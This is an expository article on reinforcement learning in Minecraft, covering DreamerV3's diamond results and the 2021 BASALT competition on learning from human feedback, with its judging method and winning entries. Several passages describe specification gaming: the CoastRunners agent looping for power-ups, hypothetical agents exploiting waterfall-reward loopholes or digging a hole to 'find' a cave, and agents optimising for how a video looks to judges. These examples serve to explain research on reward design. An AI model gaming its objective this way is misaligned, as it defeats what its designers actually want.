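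The actor and the critic learn from imagined play. Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience, and the actor plays on from there inside the world model for about 15 frames. The critic estimates how much reward would follow after that. If the world model has learned that attacking a trunk produces a log, the actor can practise chopping many times from one real encounter with a tree.

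This lets Dreamer learn more from the same amount of real play. It reuses each frame about 32 times on average, and its world model learns from every frame, including the vast majority that bring no reward. After an hour without a reward, Dreamer has at least learned what happens when it walks, turns and digs, while a standard Q-learning agent has learned very little. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that most of Dreamer's performance depended on learning to reconstruct its observations.

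Dreamer also adjusts how strongly the actor reacts to a result. The size of each update depends on

$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1, S)}$$

where R is the total reward in the imagined play, v is what the critic expected, and S is the spread between poor and good results (the 5th and 95th percentiles). The actor gets a small bonus for varied actions as well. When rewards are large, dividing by S keeps them from drowning out this bonus. When the agent has hardly found any rewards, S is close to zero, and dividing by it would blow up meaningless differences. The formula then divides by 1 instead, so the bonus dominates and the agent keeps trying different things.

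### A hundred million frames in an easier game

At 20 frames a second, 100 million frames are about 1,389 hours of play, or 58 days. Hafner and colleagues overstate this as about 100 days in the game. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rounds the hours to 1,400 and gives about 230,000 hours for the RL stage of OpenAI's VPT, which had also learned from human play. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. This is probably the training time, which was nine days on one graphics card with 64 copies of the game running.

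Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million frames, but not reliably. According to an earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it obtained one in 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. WinOrGoHome's agent found them about 50 times as often, but it had far more practice and a reward system written for the task.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier. Their agents chose from 25 readable actions, and episodes lasted up to 30 minutes instead of 15. The agents saw a full inventory, their health, and the highest number of each item they had held so far. The most important change was to let blocks break within a few frames. Hafner and colleagues calculated that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would attack 400 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Four hundred frames is 20 seconds, much longer than it takes to break a tree trunk,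 but even for 60 frames the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁴. They argued that holding down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. Their argument is reasonable, but the change removed the first obstacle that the competition's agents faced.

Another change fixed a fault in the original environment, which ended an episode when the agent broke the diamond ore, sometimes before it had picked up the diamond. If the 2021 contest had the same fault, the intro track's diamond counts may be slightly too low.

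Hafner and colleagues applied these rules to every algorithm they tested, so their paper also shows how the standard methods did with more practice. Each item was worth one point, up to 12. Dreamer averaged 9.1, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. None of the other three found a diamond, even though the team had tuned them and had run Dreamer with its default settings.

These averages imply minimum scores on the competition's scale. Later items are worth at least as much as earlier ones, so for a given average number of items, uneven results can only raise the score. PPO's average of 5.1 items corresponds to at least 20 points, Rainbow's 6.3 to at least 44, and Dreamer's 9.1 to at least 175. PPO and Rainbow had scored about 8 points in the 2019 contest. The easier rules must account for part of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

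| Agent | Practice, in frames | Human data | Engineering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elytra (Rainbow), 2019 | up to 8 million | none | one camera axis | 8.25 points |
| karolisram (PPO), 2019 | up to 8 million | none | shorter action list | 7.87 points |
| Rainbow and PDDDQN baselines, 2020 | up to 8 million | action list only | encoded actions, K-means | 0.42 and 0.11 points |
| DQfD and SQIL baselines, 2020 | up to 8 million | recordings | encoded actions, K-means | 2.39 and 2.94 points |
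| CDS, 2019 winner | up to 8 million | recordings | ten actions, subtasks from recordings | 61.61 points |
| PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, tested by Hafner and colleagues | 100 million | none | 25 actions, fast block breaking | 5.1, 6.3 and 7.1 items of 12, no diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | none | 25 actions, fast block breaking | 9.1 items of 12, diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 intro track | 2.5 billion | none | 20 actions with masking, detailed rewards | 645.55 points, diamonds in 21% of episodes |

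Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer the first algorithm, to their knowledge, to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. WinOrGoHome had already done so without human data in 2021, so the claim depends on counting that team's masking and detailed rewards as outside help. (Dreamer 4, a later system, goes the other way and learns to find diamonds from recordings alone, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).)

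### What eight million frames can prove

The competitions showed that standard RL methods were weak at this budget, although few people entered them. Those entries seldom got beyond wood. The results did not show that pure RL must fail. PPO found no diamonds in 100 million frames, even with fast block breaking, but WinOrGoHome found them regularly with the same method after 2.5 billion. Dreamer did better than PPO with the same amount of training under the same rules, so the algorithm matters as well as the number of frames.

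Hafner and colleagues found that larger versions of Dreamer learned from less play in tests on Crafter and a DeepMind Lab task. It is unknown whether a larger version could learn the diamond task within eight million frames. They did not run Dreamer under the competition's rules, and they expected that an agent starting from scratch would never get its first log with normal block breaking.

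## 2021: BASALT and its four tasks without a reward function

BASALT, the second series of MineRL competitions, began in July 2021. Its name stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. In the Diamond competitions, a program could score any agent by checking which items it had obtained, but nobody knew how to write such a program for BASALT's tasks, such as building a house that suits the village around it. Rohin Shah, who had by then moved from Berkeley to DeepMind, led the team, which included several organisers of the Diamond series.

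### Rewards that miss the point

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published a well-known example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives bonus points for power-ups along the course. An RL agent learned to go round in a loop collecting power-ups forever, so its score kept rising but it never finished the race.

Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns a high reward this way, without doing what the designer intended. In their proposal for the contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) blame the way RL treats a reward function. The algorithm takes it as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation, although its designer considered only some of them. They would rather treat the reward as possibly wrong or incomplete evidence of what the designer wants, and add evidence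 from other sources.

For many tasks, nobody can write a usable reward. A good summary of an article keeps the important details, but which ones are important depends on the article. Shah and colleagues also imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying anything. A programmer can't list in advance every case in which an assistant should stop and ask.

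The organisers also had political and safety reasons. A law can't just require AI to be "fair", because nobody knows how to define the word for a machine, but it could require developers to train their systems to match what a reasonable person would call fair. Shah and colleagues concede in the proposal that reasonable people disagree, and that such training can only match the judgement of particular people. They also cite the argument that a sufficiently powerful agent with the wrong objective could cause an existential catastrophe, and they see learning the objective from people as a natural way to reduce that risk.

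### Learning from human feedback

The organisers' name for the alternative was learning from human feedback, which means training an agent on information from people in place of a programmed reward. They used "feedback" more broadly than most people do, for anything that tells the agent what its designer wants. It includes:

- **demonstrations**, in which a person performs the task
- **comparisons**, in which a person watches two attempts and picks the better one
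- **corrections**, in which a person points to a moment in the agent's own play and explains what it should have done

On the contest page, AIcrowd suggests that demonstrations, comparisons and corrections work best together. Demonstrations help an agent get started, comparisons improve it generally, and corrections fix particular faults. For example, if an agent walks past a perfect cliff without making a waterfall, a person can mark that moment and tell it to make one there.

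By this definition, behavioural cloning is also learning from human feedback, and most of the leading Diamond entries had used it in some form. But the Diamond task already had a reward, and the recordings were meant to reduce the practice an agent needed. BASALT's tasks had no reward function, so human feedback had to replace it.

### Why Minecraft suits the problem better than Atari

Researchers usually tested such methods on Atari games or simulated robots. They hid the game's score from the agent, trained it on human feedback, and checked how high it scored. Shah and colleagues argue that a high score in these tests proves little, because the environment reveals what the agent should do. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so there is little to do except play well. Agents that receive no reward and only seek out new situations tend to score highly in these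 games.

Their other example is Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues examined GAIL, a method that rewards an agent for behaving like an expert, as judged by a discriminator at each step. They set the discriminator's output to a constant, so the agent received the same reward, log 2 (about 0.69), at every step. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. An episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls over, so the agent could collect more reward only by staying upright for longer, which is a large part of the task.

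Staying alive in Minecraft gives hardly any hint of the task. A player who survives for five minutes in a village might have built a house, penned in some sheep or done nothing. An agent that builds the house has probably learned to do so from people. Success is weaker evidence of such learning in the easiest BASALT task, finding a cave, because an agent that wanders around will sometimes walk into one, though it would still have to recognise the cave and stop there.

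### The four tasks

Each task consisted of a short English description and an environment that gave no reward. The time limits below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which lists them for the 2022 contest. That contest used the same four tasks.

| Task | Start | What the agent has to do | Supplies | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
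| FindCave | plains | find a cave and end the episode inside it | none | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | steep hills | make a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | water, a stone pickaxe and shovel, 20 cobblestones | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | a village on the plains | build a pen next to a house, with two animals of one kind inside | 64 fences, 64 gates, and food to lure animals | 5 minutes |
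| BuildVillageHouse | a village in any landscape | build a new house in the village's style, then give a tour of it | stone tools and a large stock of building materials | 12 minutes |

In 2021 every agent also carried a snowball, and throwing it ended the episode. Agents therefore had to learn to tell when they had finished, which was never necessary in the diamond task. In MakeWaterfall, the throw also represented taking a picture of the agent's view at that moment.

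Both village tasks forbid harming the village. AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* lists examples of harm, including attacking villagers, damaging houses or farms, and taking animals from existing pens, which would be the obvious shortcut to filling a new one. AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* calls for a house in an appropriate location, for instance beside the village path, and a tour in which the agent turns slowly to show all the walls and the roof. The 2022 instructions add that the house need not exactly copy its neighbours, and that the organisers were more interested in slight deviations within the same style. This preference would be very hard to program, though a person understands it immediately.

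The organisers supplied 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. Some run longer than the time an agent would have. Not all of the players completed the task, according to *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022), an account of one team's entry.

### Trying to write a reward for a waterfall

A few lines of code may not be enough to score MakeWaterfall. If a programmer gives the agent one point for having water in view when it throws the snowball, the agent can earn the point by walking to the nearest river and throwing. The organisers' example agent, which learned by behavioural cloning and had no reward to exploit, did something similar. It went to places with waterfalls but typically didn't make one. Shah and colleagues presume this is because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

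The programmer could then require the agent to empty its bucket before throwing the snowball, but the agent could do that on flat ground, look down at the puddle and throw.

A more careful reward might measure the waterfall itself:

$$R = h \times p$$

Here h is the height in blocks of the waterfall the agent made, and p is the share of the picture that falling water covers. If the agent pours water over a 20-block cliff and steps back until the waterfall fills a tenth of the picture, the reward is 20 × 0.1 = 2. If it stands right in front of the water, so that the waterfall fills nine tenths of the picture, the reward is 18, nine times as high, although nobody would call that picture scenic.

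Capping p at a tenth would fix this, but the rest of the picture could still be a bare rock wall or darkness. The programmer could add rules about sky, trees and daylight, but each would close only one loophole, and the agent could learn to exploit another.

A flawed reward can still help an unskilled agent. An agent that never pours any water would improve under even the second version. The loopholes matter more as the agent gets better at maximising its reward. But BASALT entrants couldn't have used the third version, because the contest prohibited reading a waterfall's height from the game's internal data.

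Task descriptions in English have loopholes too. An agent could "find" a cave by digging a hole and standing in it. Because people judged the results, one sentence in the 2022 instructions was enough to rule this out.

### Any method, with a limit on human help

The Diamond organisers had struggled to define how much human knowledge a team could build into its agent. BASALT mostly avoided this problem by letting teams script behaviour by hand, label pictures, collect more demonstrations or ignore the ones provided. Its proposal describes the approach as "no-holds-barred", on the grounds that people building AI systems in the real world face no such restrictions.

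The rules mainly prohibited teams from taking information from the Minecraft program beyond what the environment gave the agent. For example, a team could not use the game's data to look up the agent's distance from a tree or check whether the agent was in a village. The ban applied during training too, even if the finished agent used only the picture. The organisers reasoned that a robot's designer usually has no perfect simulator to consult.

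Teams could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train for all four tasks, and could divide both among the tasks as they liked. The Diamond research track had allowed four days for a single task. The organisers had considered allowing five hours of feedback per task, or 20 hours in total. The limits kept retraining practical, prevented teams from winning simply by using the largest network and the most human helpers, and encouraged methods that learn a lot from little feedback. If a comparison takes 20 seconds, ten hours is enough for 1,800 comparisons, an average of 450 per task.

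People outside the team had to be able to give an agent feedback, because the organisers might have to retrain it. These helpers would know Minecraft but get at most 30 minutes of instruction, so a team's code had to provide an interface in English, and AIcrowd limited the written instructions to ten pages. The helpers worked remotely and weren't always available, so a program might wait several hours for an answer, though the wait didn't count towards the four days.

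Retraining also had a different purpose than in the Diamond research track. The organisers scored the agents that teams submitted, and retrained only the leading ones to check that the results were similar. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers never had to disqualify anyone for a discrepancy.

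Teams submitted a separate agent for each task and could train each one with different code. The organisers didn't require general methods, but they hoped that counting all four tasks would make such methods more attractive than four sets of scripts.

### From two videos to a rating

To score the agents, the organisers recorded each one in several test worlds. A judge then read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and decided which did better or called it a draw. Using the same world matters because an agent that starts beside a cave has a much easier job than one that starts far away.

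The organisers turned these results into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft introduced in 2006 to match players in online games. It describes each agent's skill by an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. Leaving draws aside, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

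The function Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The constant β allows for luck, since even a good agent has bad episodes. With the usual settings, β is about 4.17, and every new agent starts with a rating of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. Suppose two new agents meet:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Uncertainty of each | Chance that A wins the next match |
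|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first match | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 50% |
| A wins | 29.4 | 20.6 | 7.2 | 77% |
| A wins again | 31.2 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 87% |
| or B wins the second match | 23.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 38% |

A's second win changes the ratings by only 1.8 points because A was already the likely winner under TrueSkill. A win for B would change them by 6.0 points because it was less likely. A draw moves two unequal ratings closer together.

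Goecks and colleagues ran a similar evaluation with 268 comparisons. On FindCave, human players had a rating of 32.90 (uncertainty 1.52) and a cloned agent had 24.32 (uncertainty 1.27). With these values, the formula gives the human a 92% chance of winning.

In the official evaluation, the organisers collected thousands of comparisons, which reduced the typical uncertainty in a rating to about 0.7. That is still large when two agents have similar ratings. If two agents are rated 25 and 26, each with this uncertainty, the higher-rated one should win about 57% of matches without draws, using the usual β, and there is about an 84% chance that it is the better agent.

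### Why the divisor is at least 1

Each task had its own ratings, and the organisers had to combine four of them into one score. If they had simply averaged the ratings, a task on which agents differed enormously would have decided the contest. So they rescaled each rating x within its task:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

Here m is the mean of all the entrants' ratings on the task, and s is the standard deviation of those ratings, not TrueSkill's uncertainty about each agent. The final score is the average of the four task scores.

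Dividing by s alone would put all tasks on the same scale, but it would also magnify meaningless differences. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30 on one task and 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 on another. Without the minimum of 1, they would score −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on both. A gap of 0.1 rating points, far smaller than the uncertainty, would count as much as a gap of 5. With the minimum, the scores on the second task are −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

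On BuildVillageHouse in 2021, the eleven entries on the leaderboard, including the organisers' baseline, scored between −0.12 and 0.18. Their spread was less than 1, so the organisers divided by the minimum of 1, and these figures are actual differences in rating. The best and worst entries were 0.3 points apart, less than half the typical uncertainty of a single rating. The minimum also applied to FindCave and the animal pen. Recalculating the published scores without it drops the winning team, KAIROS, to fourth place.

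Scores from different years are not comparable, because they only measure an agent relative to the others in the same contest. The average entrant always scores zero, even if everyone has improved. An unchanged agent that scored 0.5 against weak opponents could score −0.5 a year later against strong ones. In 2022 the organisers also changed how they recruited judges.

### What human judges gained and cost

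Shah and colleagues report that they received almost no questions about the rules, unlike the organisers of the first Diamond contest. There was less to dispute in BASALT because any method that satisfied a judge counted as progress. Judges could also describe how an agent failed, while a Diamond score only records which items it obtained.

However, judges can overlook something important or give too much weight to appearances. Shah and colleagues accepted this for the contest and wanted entrants to aim for whatever the judges would prefer. Specification gaming could therefore return, with an agent learning to make a good video instead of a good house. The tour at the end of BuildVillageHouse offers some protection, since it would expose a house with only a front wall. According to the proposal, real applications would also require someone to check that the judges' ratings match what is actually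 valuable.

The results were also noisy. Milani and colleagues report that judges called a draw in 80% of the 2021 comparisons. Shah and colleagues think the top three teams could plausibly have ranked differently in a second round of judging.

The baseline took a couple of hours to train on a single graphics card, according to VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning*, but judging was expensive. The organisers expected to spend about $100 on judging each submission, so judging as many as the same year's Diamond contest received (1,190) would have cost about $119,000. They therefore paid judges only at the end, and relied on website visitors and the entrants themselves for a provisional leaderboard. To attract volunteers, they held a lottery with five prizes of $100.

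This didn't produce enough comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the provisional one. During the contest, entrants had no reliable way to tell whether a change had improved their agent. They had to watch videos, and two versions of a weak agent often look equally bad. Teams in the Diamond series could run an agent overnight and check its average score.

The proposal did offer a partial substitute. Teams could try out their methods on an older task that has a reward, such as Treechop, and let a program play the judge. If two attempts earned rewards R₁ and R₂, the program prefers the first with probability

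$$P = \frac{e^{kR_1}}{e^{kR_1} + e^{kR_2}}$$

where k sets how reliable the simulated judge is. With k at 1, an attempt that collects three logs beats one that collects a single log 88% of the time. A team can run thousands of such comparisons for free and find out whether its code learns from comparisons at all. But the simulated judge only counts logs, so the team still needs people to tell it whether a waterfall is beautiful.

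## 2021: the first BASALT winners and a reward model that did not help

The top three teams in the first BASALT contest finished close together using very different methods. KAIROS won with a hand-written script that relied on two small trained networks. The runner-up, obsidian, used a new imitation algorithm. NotYourRL, in third place, built a reward model, a network trained on preferences to estimate how good a stretch of behaviour is. The model learned to predict the preferences but didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out of its entry.

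### A win that rests on one task

The scores come from human comparisons and are rescaled within each task so that the average entry scores zero. The last column is recalculated from the published scores.

| Team | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Average without MakeWaterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
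| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

KAIROS's average is

$$\frac{-0.23 + 2.81 + 0.15 - 0.06}{4} = 0.67$$

KAIROS's scores on the three tasks other than MakeWaterfall add up to −0.14, so its whole lead came from that one task. Without MakeWaterfall, it would have come fourth, behind obsidian, NotYourRL and a team called mina. No other team came close to it on MakeWaterfall. Dividing by the spread of the ratings limits how large such a lead can look. With eleven entries, no agent can score much above 3, even if the other ten are exactly tied.

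Shah and colleagues warned that a second round of judging could reorder the top three, and a rough calculation supports this. If each task score is uncertain by about 0.7, an average over four tasks is uncertain by about 0.35. KAIROS beat NotYourRL by 0.12, so there is roughly a 60% chance that its agent was better by this measure. The gap to the rest of the field is more convincing, since mina averaged only 0.05.

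Each of the top three did best on a different task. This pleased the organisers because it suggested that the tasks test different abilities.

### KAIROS: a script and an image classifier

KAIROS's members came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They first tried plain cloning, but they had too few recordings for it to work well. They also tried GAIL, which takes its rewards from a discriminator, but Goecks and colleagues write that the large observation space and the limit on computing time made it infeasible.

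So the team wrote a state machine, a program that is always in one of several steps and moves to the next when some condition holds. For MakeWaterfall it has five steps:

1. Walk around the mountains until the agent is at the top of one, looking over a cliff.
2. Place extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. Look down and empty the water bucket.
4. Walk forward, away from the water.
5. Turn around and throw the snowball.

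The agent learned to walk around by behavioural cloning, from recordings in which the team had masked every action except movement. The team wrote the rest of the list by hand. KAIROS's agent pours water every time it gets to step 3, whereas the organisers' cloned baseline seldom poured any.

The program uses an image classifier to detect when it is at the top of a mountain. The team labelled 81,888 frames from the human recordings using 13 labels, such as "inside a cave", "facing a wall" and "has animals". More than half of the labels were "none", and only 1.3% were "inside a cave", so the team sampled frames with rare labels more often during training. At one frame a second, the labelling would have taken almost 23 hours. The contest's ten-hour limit on human feedback evidently applied only to feedback given during training.

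The rules didn't let an agent read its position from the game, so the team estimated it from the agent's own actions. Walking covers about 4.3 metres a second, or 0.216 metres a frame, and the agent's heading is the sum of its camera turns so far. The program kept a map of where the classifier had detected animals, water and open ground. Once the pen was finished, the program could lead the agent back to the animals and then return to the pen with them. The estimate assumes flat ground and free movement. If an agent walks against a wall for ten seconds, its estimated position will be off by 43 metres, and the team had no reliable way to detect this.

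For the pen and the house, the agent looked for open ground and then repeated the building actions from one of the human recordings. So it presumably built much the same house in every village, although the task asked for the local style.

In an online discussion of the contest, *BASALT*, the organisers had predicted that hand-written rules "won't suffice", except for rules that took a lot of effort to design. KAIROS probably falls under this exception, since Stanford HAI's *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022) reports that the team spent about five months writing its knowledge of the tasks into code.

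### What the script and the cloned walking contributed

The team tested its design by having seven people compare videos of four kinds of player. The "hybrid" agent is the one described above, and the "engineered" agent differs only in exploring with random movements instead of cloned walking. The table shows TrueSkill ratings based on which player people judged to have done the task best.

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
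|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 24.32 | 15.16 | 21.87 | 19.83 | 20.30 |
| Engineered | 24.29 | 23.16 | 23.56 | 25.81 | 24.21 |
| Hybrid | 25.14 | 26.53 | 26.49 | 23.81 | 25.49 |
| Humans | 32.90 | 24.39 | 33.89 | 39.05 | 32.56 |

Most of the improvement over cloning came from the script and the classifier. Using cloned walking instead of random movement added another 1.3 points on average. Each rating is uncertain by at least 1.2 points, so this gain is probably real (about 90% likely, if the errors in the ratings are independent). On the house-building task, the agent that moved at random did better.

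The name "engineered" is a little misleading, because that agent still uses the trained classifier. The team didn't test the script without the classifier, so the value of the 81,888 labels is unknown.

On FindCave, all three agents performed about equally, which fits the official scores of −0.23 for KAIROS and −0.26 for the cloning baseline. The script adds little on this task because the agent only has to walk around until the classifier detects a cave.

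On MakeWaterfall, the hybrid agent beat the human players in 70% of direct comparisons. Goecks and colleagues suggest that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to follow the task description. They also took longer to choose a place for the waterfall. The result therefore mostly reflects mediocre recordings, which also put an agent that learned only from them at a disadvantage.

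The judges also rated how human each player looked. The cloned agent, which had learned only from people, came last with an average of 20.09, while the agent that moved at random had 26.02. Goecks and colleagues attribute the low score to the cloned agent often getting stuck in water, which the scripted agents had a routine to escape. KAIROS also won the contest's prize for the most human-like agent.

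### obsidian: one network for the reward and the policy

The obsidian team was Edmund Mills and Divyansh Garg, a Stanford student. They had three weeks to prepare and used IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning), an algorithm that Garg had developed with colleagues at Stanford (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021).

IQ-Learn is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of good behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. In ordinary RL, the reward function is given. GAIL also does inverse RL, using two networks, one that supplies the reward and one trained to maximise it. Training is unstable because both networks keep changing.

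IQ-Learn trains only a Q-network. The overall value of a situation is the same smooth maximum that SQIL uses:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

The policy, meaning the probability of each action, follows directly from these values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

So does the reward. In soft Q-learning, the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next situation s′. Solving for the reward gives

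$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

Suppose an agent facing a tree can either attack, with a value of 5, or walk away, with a value of 3. It will attack with a probability of 88%. If attacking leads to a situation with a value of 4.5, walking away leads to one with a value of 4, and γ is 0.99, then the network implies a reward of 5 − 0.99 × 4.5 = 0.55 for attacking and 3 − 0.99 × 4 = −0.96 for walking away, without anyone programming these rewards or training a second network to learn them.

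Training looks for the Q-network that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{human and agent}}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The first term raises the implied reward of what people did in the recordings. The function φ keeps it from growing without limit. One version is

$$\phi(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}$$

With α at 0.5, a reward of 1 contributes 0.5 to the objective, while a reward of 2 contributes nothing.

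The second term is an average over human frames and frames from the agent's own play, mixed in equal parts in the version that worked best for Garg and colleagues. For the agent's own play, it equals the implied reward the agent collects plus a bonus for varied actions. Training lowers this term, so behaviour that occurs only in the agent's play loses value. As the agent's play becomes more like the recordings, the two terms increasingly cancel out. SQIL, by contrast, always gives the agent's frames a reward of 0, however well the agent plays.

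IQ-Learn is also closely related to behavioural cloning. If the second average covers only human frames and φ(x) = x, the terms with V(s′) cancel, leaving the average of Q(s, a) − V(s). This difference is the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the person's action, and behavioural cloning maximises its average. The squared term and the agent's own frames make IQ-Learn take consequences into account.

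Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on Atari games with 20 demonstrations per game. It scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale from random play to expert play. GAIL was still close to random play after a million steps.

### Why the waterfall needs a memory

The cloning baseline chooses each action from the current image alone. AIcrowd points out that when such an agent sees a waterfall, it has no good way of knowing whether it made the waterfall or found it. It should stop and take a picture only if it made the waterfall, and otherwise it still has work to do.

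The obsidian agent used an LSTM as its memory. On MakeWaterfall, this helped it learn to stay nearby after pouring the water and then end the episode, instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues call this a significant difference between success and failure. Training on longer sequences of frames helped particularly on this task. The memory also helped with swimming, where the agent has to keep repeating the same action.

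KAIROS's state machine solves the same problem without any learning. An agent at step 4 must have poured its water, because it can't get there any other way. This may account for part of the gap between KAIROS's 2.81 and obsidian's 0.21. Much of the rest probably comes from the pouring itself, which KAIROS guaranteed and obsidian's agent had to learn from rare examples.

On the other three tasks, obsidian used the same method for each and scored higher than KAIROS. The team still made some choices by hand. It converted the controls into a list of actions, removed the frames in which players did nothing, and let the agent end an episode only when the network was confident enough, because the agent tended to stop too early.

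The agent had obvious weaknesses. Stanford HAI reports that the agent once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once caged a villager instead of an animal. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate*, the agent's pens often did not fully enclose the animals, and it tended to abandon a messy, half-finished house and start another.

*Learning to Imitate* also credits IQ-Learn with first place in the contest. The algorithm's code page, *IQ-Learn*, instead lists it as first among entries that used only recorded demonstrations and second overall. The official list of prizes has no separate category for such entries.

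### NotYourRL: learning a reward from preferences

NotYourRL's plan was the closest to what many researchers would now mean by learning from human feedback. The approach goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and an RL agent used its output as a reward. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. Reward models trained on human preferences have since become a standard part of training language models, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* explains.

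The reward model gives each frame a number, and the sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's total, R. P₁, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2, is calculated from the two totals with the formula used for the simulated judge in the BASALT proposal, with k = 1.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the preference loss, summed over all the pairs:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P_1 + \mu_2 \log (1 - P_1)\big]$$

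Here μ₁ is 1 if the person preferred clip 1 and 0 if they preferred clip 2, and μ₂ is the reverse. For a tie, both are 0.5. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1, so the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance. If the person preferred clip 1, the loss is 0.31. If they preferred clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the totals much more, pushing them towards the opposite order.

NotYourRL followed *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which added demonstrations to this method. The paper's agent first learned to imitate people by DQfD, the form of Q-learning that CDS used in the 2019 Diamond contest, and then trained on rewards from the reward model. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for it to beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games. In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips and chose the one with the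 higher game score.

NotYourRL ran short of time and didn't ask people to compare clips. Instead, its code generated the preferences by rule:

| Preferred clip | Rejected clip |
|---|---|
| human play | the agent's play |
| the agent's play | random actions |
| later in an episode | earlier in an episode |

The team chose the last rule because it assumed that most of the reward in these tasks comes towards the end.

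The reward model predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training the agent on its rewards did not visibly change the agent's behaviour. NotYourRL therefore submitted only the Q-network that had learned by imitation. That network came third overall and had the best score on the animal pen, so the team's ranking is not evidence for its reward model. The organisers also gave the team their prize for the most creative research.

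### Why good predictions may not help the agent

An accuracy of 80% sounds good, but a model can achieve it without knowing anything about the task. Suppose the three kinds of pair are equally common. A model that can always tell human play, agent play and random play apart, and guesses whenever it has to tell late from early, is right in

$$\frac{100\% + 100\% + 50\%}{3} = 83\%$$

of cases. Telling the players apart may be quite easy. Random actions make the camera jerk around, and an unskilled agent might stare at the ground or walk into a wall. The reward model can use any such difference, whether or not it has to do with waterfalls.

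The rules also rank clips wrongly in important cases. A clip of the agent making a fine waterfall still ranks below any clip of a person, including one who is only walking uphill. Most of the recorded frames for this task show people walking, so an agent that follows the resulting reward may learn to walk around like them.

Comparing late clips with early ones should tell us more about progress, but it is unreliable too. An agent might pass a cave in the first minute and fall into a lake in the second, and the rule would rank the lake higher. If someone in a recording did find a cave, the late clips are probably dark, so the model could learn to reward darkness. The agent could then earn that reward by digging a hole.

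The agent most needs a way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. In the table, only the rule about time compares two clips of the agent's own play. A person who watched one attempt end near a cave and another end in a lake could have said which was better.

Ibarz and colleagues had also tried automatically labelling demonstrations as better than the agent's play. The labels helped in three games where it is hard to find any reward by exploring, hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor, and made no significant difference in most of the others. But Ibarz and colleagues added these labels to comparisons based on the score, whereas NotYourRL had only automatic labels. They note that such labels make the method closely related to GAIL, which KAIROS had already found impractical for these tasks.

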